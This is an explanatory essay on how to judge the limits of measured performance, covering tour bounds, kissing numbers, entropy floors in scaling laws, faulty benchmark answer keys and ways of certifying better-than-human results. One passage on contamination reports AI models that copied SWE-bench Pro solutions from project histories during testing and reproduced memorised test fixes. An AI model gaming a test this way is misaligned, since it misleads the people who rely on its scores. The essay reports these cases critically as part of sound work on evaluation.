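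Suppose there are six villages in two groups of three, with 1 kilometre between villages in the same group and 10 kilometres between villages in different groups. If the only rule is that the links at each village must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving, the shortest solution is two separate loops totalling 6 kilometres. This is a valid but poor lower bound. Adding the rule that the links between any group of villages and the rest must add up to at least two excludes the separate loops and raises the bound to 24 kilometres. A tour of 24 kilometres exists, so it must be the shortest.

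A gap can shrink because someone finds a better solution or proves a better bound. In December 2003, the best known world tour was 7,516,353,779 metres long, and the University of Waterloo put it at most 0.076 percent above the optimum. Since then, the record has fallen by 598 kilometres and the lower bound has risen by roughly 1,600 kilometres. Because of the higher bound, the 2003 tour is now known to be within 0.055 percent of the optimum.

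A solution can also have no room for improvement while there is still a gap between it and the proven bound. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding good tours, produced a first solution within an hour of receiving the data and one 0.09 percent shorter the next day. Proving that the second tour was optimal took another two months, and the whole computation used about 44 years of processor time.

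### Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, as one can check with coins, and in three it is 12. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24 (Cohn and Li, 2024, *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*).

In 11 dimensions, the record was 582 spheres for about 40 years, until a mathematician raised it to 592 in 2022. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, then found an arrangement of 593. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents sharing their work on a public platform reached 594 and later 604. The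 updated table in Cohn and Li lists 604 as the lower bound and 868 as the upper bound, so the true number could be up to 44 percent higher than the record. In percentage terms, this gap is about 900 times as large as the one for the world tour.

To prove the lower bound, one lists 604 directions and checks exactly that every pair is at least 60 degrees apart. While searching for an arrangement of 594 spheres, one agent reduced its measure of overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰, but the arrangement still wasn't valid. The agent then found that certain products of the coordinates were close to whole numbers, and rounding them produced an exact solution.

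An upper bound has to cover every possible arrangement, so mathematicians derive it, as with the tours, from conditions that every valid arrangement must satisfy. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) recounts that an early version of this method proved the exact values in 8 dimensions (240) and 24 dimensions (196,560). In 11 dimensions, the best proven upper bound is still far above the number of spheres in the best known arrangement. AlphaEvolve couldn't help with upper bounds, because its researchers had no framework for using it to prove strong ones.

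A record's age is weak evidence that it is optimal. John Leech's 1967 arrangement in 17 dimensions has 5,346 spheres touching a central sphere, with no room for another. But Cohn and Li changed the signs of some coordinates and got a different arrangement of 5,346 spheres, with room for 384 more. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reported new records in 19 other dimensions.

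If a test scores systems against the best known result, its maximum therefore changes whenever someone improves on that result. AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres were 100.2 percent of the previous record and are 98.2 percent of the current one. They are only 68.3 percent of the proven upper bound, which may not be achievable.

### The lowest possible error on noisy data

In prediction, chance can set the limit. Suppose a forecaster has to predict rain or no rain from a satellite picture. On half of all days, the picture is of a kind that rain follows 90 percent of the time, and on the other half, rain follows 70 percent of the time. The best strategy is to predict rain every day, which is wrong on 10 percent of the first kind of day and 30 percent of the second, or 20 percent overall. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error:

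Bayes error = average over all inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely outcome)

If chance in the weather limits forecast accuracy to 80 percent, a forecaster with 78 percent accuracy has two points of headroom, not 22. This limit can apply even when every label in the answer key is correct.

Better information can lower the Bayes error. Suppose a barometer separates the doubtful days into two groups, three quarters with a 90 percent chance of rain and one quarter with a 10 percent chance. The forecaster can now be right 90 percent of the time on every kind of day, so the minimum error falls from 20 to 10 percent. The 20 percent limit applies only to forecasts made from the picture alone.

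### The entropy of text

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving a probability to each possible token. Their loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. If the true probabilities are p, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose that after "She poured a cup of", the next word is "tea" 60 percent of the time and "coffee" 40 percent. The entropy is 0.673 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A model that gives each word 50 percent has an average loss of 0.693, and one that gives "tea" 90 percent has an average loss of 0.984. The lowest possible average loss is 0.673, which a model reaches by giving the exact probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that more parameters or training data can reduce only the part of the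 loss above the entropy.

More context can lower the entropy itself, as the barometer lowered the forecaster's minimum error. If an earlier sentence mentions that the woman never drinks coffee, "tea" becomes nearly certain. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) studies how the entropy of the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer, and notes that a model's loss is an upper bound on that entropy.

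A language model's loss is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of text, just as the length of any known tour is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. But nobody has proved a useful lower bound for the entropy of ordinary text. Direct estimates don't settle its value, because they converge extremely slowly as more text is included, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). Researchers instead estimate the entropy by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extending it.

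### The floor in scaling laws

The best-known curve is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. If the formula is right, E is the entropy of the text, given the context available to the models.

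Under this formula, steady progress toward E looks like a slowdown in the raw loss. With the exponents from a later fit (0.35 and 0.37), halving the distance to E takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much data, or about 50 times as much computing power. A model whose loss is 0.16 above E would improve by 0.08 with the first fiftyfold increase and by only 0.04 with the second, although the distance halves each time.

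Measuring the distance between the loss and its floor, E, requires knowing E. Suppose the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.91, a drop of 4.5 percent. If E is 1.82, this halves the distance to the floor, but if E is 1.69, it cuts the distance by only 29 percent.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave the first of two published estimates of E for Chinchilla, 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a figure and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that their software had stopped before finding the best fit because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them.

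The two curves give very different forecasts when extended beyond Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If this ratio stays the same, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about 12 times Chinchilla's computing power under the original fit, but about 6,500 times under the new one. Reaching 1.80 takes roughly 150 times Chinchilla's computing power under the original fit and is impossible under the new one.

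Correcting the software doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because a low floor with a slow decline can look almost the same over the measured range as a high floor with a fast one. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. These curves implied amounts of computing power for one target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread came from the standard procedure's failure to find the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

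Other conclusions from the same data can be more reliable than the estimate of E. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) refitted Chinchilla data and found that the confidence interval for the exponent relating optimal model size to computing power was more than 40 times as wide as the original. Its central estimate still supported the original advice to increase parameters and training data at the same rate.

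The estimated floor also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193, and the more flexible Farseer formula gave 0.0000008. The paper argues that a floor near zero is plausible because almost every passage of 4,000 tokens occurs only once in a finite collection, so only one token follows it there. This is a good argument about memorising the collection but a weak one about predicting new code, because two programmers who have written the same 4,000 tokens may still continue differently.

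*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a more recent estimate of 0.317 nats per byte as the floor for web text from August 2026, with a wide range of 0.260 to 0.334. These numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, which are per token, because most tokens are several bytes long. A model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte would be between 0.07 and 0.14 above the floor.

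Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also study a way to show that models have some room to improve without knowing E. They combine the predictions of several models, which gives a lower loss than the models' average. The average loss must be above the floor by at least that difference, just as finding a shorter tour proves that the old one wasn't optimal. The method doesn't detect errors that all the models share.

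### Three kinds of limit

| Limit | Examples | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the task | Rain after a given satellite picture; the next word of a text | Better information or a different task, but not a better predictor |
| Mathematical proof | No world tour under 7,512,218,268 metres; no more than 868 kissing spheres in 11 dimensions | A stronger proof can tighten the bound, but no solution can beat it |
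| Best known result | A world tour of 7,515,755,912 metres; 604 kissing spheres in 11 dimensions | Anyone who finds a better solution |

Only noise and proven bounds limit what a future system can do. A record shows that a result is possible, but it becomes a known limit only when someone proves that no better result exists, as happened with the Korean tour. E is an estimate of a noise limit, so if a model's loss on some text fell below the fitted value, that would show the estimate was too high for that text.

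### What a small gap is worth

The world tour is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the best possible route, a difference that would matter little to a traveller. At 1,000 kilometres a day, the tour would take more than 20 years, and the best route would save at most three and a half days.

In trading, a similarly small gap in accuracy can account for most of the possible profit. Suppose nobody can predict whether a share will rise or fall with more than 52 percent accuracy, and a trader manages 51 percent. If each trade wins or loses one dollar and costs 1.5 cents in fees, the trader makes half a cent per trade on average, while a trader at the limit makes 2.5 cents, five times as much.

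The value can also depend on where the remaining errors fall. Suppose only one continuation of a text is ever right, and a model's loss is 0.02 nats per token above the floor. If the excess is spread evenly, the model gives every correct token a probability of 98 percent, so a program that always picks the likeliest token makes no mistakes. If the whole excess falls on one token in 500, the model gives that token a probability of about one in 22,000, and the program will almost certainly get it wrong, even though it could be the dose in a summary of a patient's notes.

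## Errors in the answer key

Errors in an answer key limit the score a system can reach, but not how well it can do the task. If the key is wrong on a share e of the items, a system that is always right scores 1 − e. It could score higher only by giving some of the wrong answers that the key lists as correct.

Let a be the share of correctly keyed items that a system gets right, and m the share of wrongly keyed items on which it matches the key. Then

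score = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose a 100-item test has five items with wrong answers in the key. System A answers 99 items correctly and misses one whose key is correct, so it scores 94. System B misses two items whose keys are correct and matches the wrong key on three of the other five, so it scores 96. B made at least five real mistakes and A made only one, but B scores two points higher. In log-odds, A's true accuracy is at least 1.65 higher than B's, while its measured score is 0.43 lower.

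Errors in the answer key distort log-odds most when accuracy is near its ceiling. The table is based on the assumptions that 1 percent of the answers in the key are wrong and that the system never matches a wrong one.

| True accuracy | Score | True log-odds | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 6.91 | 4.50 |

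If a share e = 1 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, raising true accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.31 to the log-odds of true accuracy but only 0.60 to the log-odds of the score. The ceiling adjustment described earlier recovers the difference if e is known.

Some benchmark makers think that key errors matter little for comparisons. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which presents a test whose reference answers a language model wrote, argues that such errors affect all models equally and so don't distort rankings. That is correct if every system has the same m. The gap between two systems then shrinks by the factor 1 − e, and their order stays the same. But if m differs, B overtakes A whenever

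e(m_B − m_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B)

If 5 percent of the keys are wrong and system A leads system B by ten percentage points on the correctly keyed items, B can't catch up even by matching every wrong key. If A leads by only one point, B can overtake it if its match rate on the wrong keys is just over 19 percentage points higher than A's. Key errors are therefore unlikely to reorder systems that are far apart, but they can easily reorder the leaders on a nearly saturated test. When a language model writes the key, closely related models may make the same errors and so match more of the wrong keys than their rivals do.

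### Wrong, ambiguous and unsolvable items

The coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have examples of most kinds of faulty item. Both take their tasks from changes that programmers made to real software projects. The AI system gets the old code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key.

When an answer key is wrong, correct answers can be marked as errors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of 100 random tasks with help from Claude, describes a task involving an operator that should return "true" when a value is not on a list. The programmers first wrote it backwards, and the benchmark copied their original tests, so a correct solution fails. Faulty software can also produce wrong keys. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined RuleArena Tax, a test of tax calculations,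 and found that the program used to generate the reference answers did not apply an instruction to keep one line from falling below zero. Restoring that rule changed 27 of 300 answers.

An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer, but the key accepts only one. If an item has two equally good readings, a perfect system passes it about half the time, so its score depends partly on luck.

An unsolvable item leaves out information the system needs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name for the function will fail. Another task has tests for three separate bugs but a description of only one.

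Faults can also raise a system's score. One SWE-bench Pro task requires that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests still supply an email address, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Sometimes the question and the answer key are both fine, but the grading program is at fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid when marked by one common evaluation framework. About 28 of those were grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the AI model. On the two benchmarks that use fixed rules to mark answers, most of the errors came from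 the grader.

### Why errors collect among the failures

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 50 of a test's 1,000 items. A system that gives the true answer 99 percent of the time fails nearly all of those 50 and about ten others, so roughly five in six of its failures come from errors in the key. A system that is right 60 percent of the time also fails most of the 50, but it fails about 380 others too, so only around one in ten of its failures comes from the key. Failures by more accurate systems are therefore more useful for finding mistakes in the key.

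Agreement between systems on an answer that differs from the key is further evidence of an error in the key, since a question usually has many possible wrong answers on which mistaken systems could split. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 language models on medical questions and found 94 questions on which no model matched the key and at least eight agreed on another answer. Its audit rejected the key for 59 of these questions but not for the other 35, which suggests that models often share mistakes. The auditors were also AI models and could share those mistakes, so 59 is only a rough count of the errors in the key.

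Keeping only the questions that AI systems fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. If 2 percent of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and the models solve 90 percent of the rest, the filter keeps about 20 questions with wrong keys and 98 good ones. The filter alone increases the error rate from 2 to about 17 percent.

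Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found even higher error rates in some subjects. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. In physics, experts removed flawed questions and corrected the marking. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, average accuracy over four attempts then rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 47.0 to 75.7 percent for Claude Fable 5. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 to 3 percentage points.

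### Error rates and the samples behind them

Researchers were finding errors in popular test sets well before chatbots. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten image, text and audio datasets, then asked people to check them. About half of the flagged labels were confirmed to be wrong. The average error rate was at least 3.3 percent, and the rate for the photographs in ImageNet was at least 6 percent. The true rates could be higher because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

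Beyer and colleagues relabeled ImageNet's validation photographs in *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020). Recent progress looked substantially smaller on the new labels, and the best models agreed with them more closely than the original labels did. Gema and colleagues created MMLU-Redux by having people recheck 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a language model benchmark (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). They estimated that 6.5 percent of all MMLU questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked.

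More recent audits differ in how they chose what to check. *SALUS* (2026) drew a random sample from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged suspicious SWE-bench Pro tasks, which AI agents and software engineers then reviewed separately. Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and lists the changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

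| Test | Items checked | Faulty among those checked | Faulty in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 1,534 development questions | 200 at random | 34.0% | 27–41% (95% interval) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 138 that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 731 public tasks | 286 that the filter flagged | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |
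| FrontierMath, 350 problems | All | 42% | 42% |

The 59.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified is the highest of the four headline rates, but it applies to the 138 problems most likely to be faulty, so it amounts to about 82 of the test's 500 problems. If those 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit, so at least part of the slowdown OpenAI was investigating probably came from the test's faulty problems.

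OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of its public tasks were broken. The best model had already passed 80.3 percent of the public tasks. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, an honest programmer could pass at most about 70 percent. Some broken tasks must therefore have accepted incomplete work, or models must have guessed or known the hidden requirements.

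The estimated error rate for FrontierMath rose sharply with closer review. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) cites an original estimate of 7 percent and assumes 10 percent to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out in June, after what *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes as a human review. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

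As of October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 remained unsolved in every recorded run, and Epoch AI judged that about 20 percent of the problems were out of reach for the models of the time. The later review found errors in 43 percent of the problems in those tiers, which would be about 124 of the 290. The flawed problems and the unsolved ones can't be exactly the same, since an error doesn't always change the answer, but errors probably explain why many problems went unsolved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the test raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar.

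An answer key can still contain errors after the test's makers correct it. BIRD's maintainers updated their benchmark in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty tasks that *SALUS* had found remained unchanged.

### Rechecking only the failures

Checking only a system's failures is an efficient way to find errors in the answer key, but it gives a biased estimate of the system's true accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 40 of them with wrong keys. A system gives the true answer to 30 of those 40 and matches the wrong key on the other ten. It also makes 50 mistakes on correctly keyed items. Its true accuracy is 94 percent, but its score is 92 percent. Auditors recheck its 80 failures and correct the 30 wrong keys they find, which raises the score to 95 percent. This is one point too high because they didn't check the ten wrong answers that were marked correct.

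False alarms also raise the score. If the auditors had instead removed 20 good items from among the 80 failures, the score would have risen from 92 to 93.9 percent without any error being corrected. A rise in scores after an audit is therefore hard to interpret. In the medical study, removing 125 questions with rejected keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. But of the 612 questions the auditor examined, 552 were ones that the leading models disagreed on or that all 12 models failed, so removing questions from that group at random would also have raised most scores. The order of the models hardly changed, except that two models that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart.

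That study did take precautions. Its auditor saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question came from, and 60 of the questions were chosen at random from those every model had answered correctly. A second reviewer was told to defend the key, and 125 of the auditor's 136 objections survived that challenge.

Of all the errors, an audit of failures is most likely to miss lenient tests. The audit of 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks found many tests that barely checked the required feature. OpenAI's engineers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, while its AI agents did so in 4.1 percent. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have missed others.

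Checking a random sample of passes would reduce the bias, and AI tools have made this much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex tasks with five models at under $15. Its method found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, and the test's makers later confirmed them. Experts still need to review what the models flag, which probably costs far more than $15.

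### Learning the mistakes

A system can score above the ceiling of 1 − e if the answer key was in its training data. People usually worry about contamination, the presence of test material in training data, because it lets a system memorize correct answers. It also lets the system memorize the key's wrong answers, which no amount of skill would produce.

OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which is correct. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months.

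To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task and try to draw out details they shouldn't know. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem on some tasks. This shows that they had seen part of the test, but not how much that raised their scores. Models can also look answers up during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

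Systems can learn an answer key's mistakes without seeing the test. If the same people label the training and test photographs and consistently confuse two kinds of beetle, a network that learns this error will repeat it on the test and be marked correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced such systematic errors more than smaller ones did. Correcting the labels didn't change the overall rankings, but smaller networks often scored higher than larger ones on the mislabelled images once the labels were corrected.

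Known errors in an answer key can help show what a system has learned. Suppose an examiner knowingly leaves the wrong key on 20 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A system that knows the subject should match almost none of the wrong keys, and one that guesses should match about five. A guessing system would match 12 or more only about once in 1,000 tests. A system that does so may have seen the key or picked up the same misconceptions as the people who wrote it, and in both cases its score overstates its ability.

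## Why human answers cannot certify better-than-human performance

Auditors can correct an answer key only if they have something more reliable to check it against, and for many tasks they don't. For questions such as whether an essay is well argued or whether a shadow on a scan looks dangerous, the key is often expert opinion, and a system's score is how often it agrees with the experts. A system that copies the experts, mistakes included, then gets the highest possible score, while a system that is better than the experts loses a mark each time it is right and they are wrong.

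Suppose that an expert answers 95 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and that the expert's answers serve as the key. If h is the expert's accuracy, a is the system's, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

This is the earlier formula for a key with errors. Its second term covers questions that both get wrong, where they agree because there is only one wrong answer.

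| System | Accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 95% |
| Better than the expert, independent errors | 99% | 94.1% |
| Second expert, independent errors | 95% | 90.5% |
| Copy of the expert | 95% | 100% |

When a system's errors are independent of the expert's, agreement still ranks systems correctly, because each extra point of accuracy adds 0.9 points of agreement. The ranking can fail when a system shares some of the expert's errors. Suppose a system is wrong on 5 percent of the questions, and the expert also gets half of those wrong. The two disagree on the 2.5 percent where only the system is wrong and the 2.5 percent where only the expert is wrong, so the system scores 95 percent, the same as a perfect system. AI systems that learn from human labels could easily share errors with the expert.

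Very high agreement with an expert rules out performance much better than the expert's. When the system and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of questions on which they disagree. If the expert is 95 percent accurate, a system that agrees with the expert on 95 percent of questions could be anywhere from 90 to 100 percent accurate, but one that agrees on 99 percent must be between 94 and 96 percent accurate.

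### Panels of experts

A panel makes a better answer key than one expert. If three experts are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3 percent of the time. A perfect system would score 99.3 percent against the panel, while a fourth expert of the same quality would score 94.3 percent. The panel's answers can therefore show that a system beats a typical expert, but not that it beats the panel. Adding more experts removes only the errors they don't share. If every expert gets the same 3 percent of questions wrong, no panel can be right more than 97 percent of the time.

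Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use agreement among annotators to test whether a system beats the average annotator, without knowing any of the correct answers. Their method compares two bounds:

- Two annotators who are both right must agree, so the rate at which they agree limits how often they can both be right. If one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy is at most about the square root of the average agreement between pairs. For the experts in the table, that is √0.905, or 95.1 percent.
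- The system's accuracy is at least its agreement with the panel. This assumes that when the panel is wrong, the system is more likely to be right than to repeat the panel's mistake.

A system is better than the average annotator if its agreement with the majority is higher than the limit for the average annotator. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, that limit was 87.9 percent and the best model agreed with the majority on 91.9 percent. Xu and colleagues were over 99.9 percent confident that it outperformed the average annotator. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the best model also exceeded the limit, with 97.1 percent against 93.9 percent, but they were only 62 percent confident because the test was smaller. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, no model exceeded the limit.

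The method's weak point is its assumption that the system doesn't repeat the panel's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption on pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the correct answers, and it held. But the models in that test learned from computer-generated pictures, so they had little chance to pick up the annotators' errors, much less than language models trained on human labels have.

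Shared errors can also make the method miss the best system. Suppose five experts are each right 95 percent of the time, but all give the same wrong answer on 3 percent of the questions. Pairs of experts agree on 96.1 percent of questions, which raises the limit for the average expert to 98.0 percent. A perfect system agrees with the panel on only 97.0 percent and fails the test, while a system that copies the panel's answers agrees on 100 percent and passes.

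The argument against human answer keys doesn't apply when people can recognise a right answer they couldn't find themselves. Somebody who can't factor 8,051 can still check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. When answers are harder to check, experts may correct their own after reading the system's reasoning, but that reasoning can also persuade them to accept a wrong one.

### Claims of superhuman language understanding

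By 2023, AI systems had outscored people on several well-known language tests, and some researchers called the tasks solved. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked at how the test makers had measured the human scores. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six, sometimes by a wide margin.

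On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a small part of the test that the systems took. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test. They scored 89.0 percent, and the best system scored 92.4. With 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

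The people tested may also not have done their best. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and those on six others $23.75. Some human scores came from a majority vote of several workers and others from an average of individuals, so "human performance" meant different things on different tasks. Tedeschi and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the keyed answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it, so a careful reader loses the mark.

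Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence either that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. Better-paid people and larger samples would make such comparisons fairer, but if the answer key consists of human answers, a system that merely copied them would still get full marks.

### Proofs, outcomes and contests

Checking a formal proof takes almost no human judgement. A small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, so the result stands even if no person could have found the proof or can follow it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant. A proof also certifies only one result, and it doesn't show how difficult that result was. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, points out that even in theorem proving, nobody knows a problem's difficulty until someone solves it. A theorem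 may be unproved because few mathematicians have tried to prove it.

In medicine, laboratory results and later events can replace expert opinion as the answer key. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (2021) compared models trained to find prostate cancer on scans, some with radiologists' labels and some with pathologists' labels. The models trained on pathologists' labels generally detected more cancers. But one group of patients had only radiologists' labels to score against, and there the model trained on radiologists' labels did slightly better than the others. The copying argument predicts this reversal, although the patients also differed between the comparisons, so the answer key may not explain all of it.

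Outcomes can also show that a system is better than a whole panel. Suppose a system and a panel disagree on 60 patients, and later events show that the system was right on 40 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 70 such comparisons. Scoring against the panel's opinions would have marked the system wrong on all 60 patients.

However, outcomes take time and are available only for some cases. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on how people learn from a cancer-detection system, counted a nodule as malignant if tissue removed in surgery confirmed it, and as benign if it didn't change significantly for three years. A nodule that surgeons removed and found to be harmless would meet neither condition. The AI system was right on 25 of the 30 cases. The 95 percent interval for its accuracy is roughly 65 to 94 percent, which is too wide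 to show whether it was better or worse than most doctors.

A decision can also prevent the outcome needed to judge it from being observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if a judge jails the suspect. When chance affects the outcome, a good decision can turn out badly, so it takes many cases to separate skill from luck.

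Contests need no answer key because the rules decide who won. They are the clearest evidence that chess and Go programs are better than people. But as Fluri and colleagues note, people can judge a strong chess program's whole games but not its individual moves. A contest also reveals only the weaknesses that opponents exploit, which is why KataGo's flaw went unnoticed for so long. Many skills have no contest with an objective winner. If an audience votes on a debate between a person and an AI system, the result is again a human judgement.

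### Consistency checks

Two answers can contradict each other even if nobody knows the right answer to either question. Fluri and colleagues use such contradictions to find errors without an answer key. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

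Such checks can put an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and the opposite of each, and answers "yes" to both versions of 40 of them. At least 40 of its 2,000 answers are then wrong, so its accuracy on them is at most 98 percent.

Fluri and colleagues ran such checks on the superhuman chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game in positions without pawns or castling, but doing so changed the program's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent of 200,000 such positions. In a position from a master-level game, playing the program's recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68 percent to zero. Letting the program search eight times as many positions per move reduced the number of inconsistencies only by a factor of 3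 to 6.6. A method designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

Language models in 2023 were much less consistent. When GPT-4 estimated the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, the sum was more than 20 points away from 100 percent on 10.9 percent of questions. Telling it to consider both versions together reduced this to 2.9 percent. But the rate at which it gave very different answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, so training a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general.

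A system can pass these consistency checks without being accurate. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question is useless, but still gives an event and its opposite chances that add up to 100 percent, gives the same answer however the question is worded, and satisfies Bayes' rule, which connects the chance of A given B with the chance of B given A. The checks can therefore prove that a system makes mistakes, but not that it makes fewer than people do.

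### The C-test

An examiner who starts from a solution can write a problem they couldn't solve themselves. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers and ask for the factors. Marking is easy because the examiner already knows the answer. But the problem may be easier than it looks, or have another valid solution that the examiner didn't think of. Skill at constructed puzzles also may not carry over to other work.

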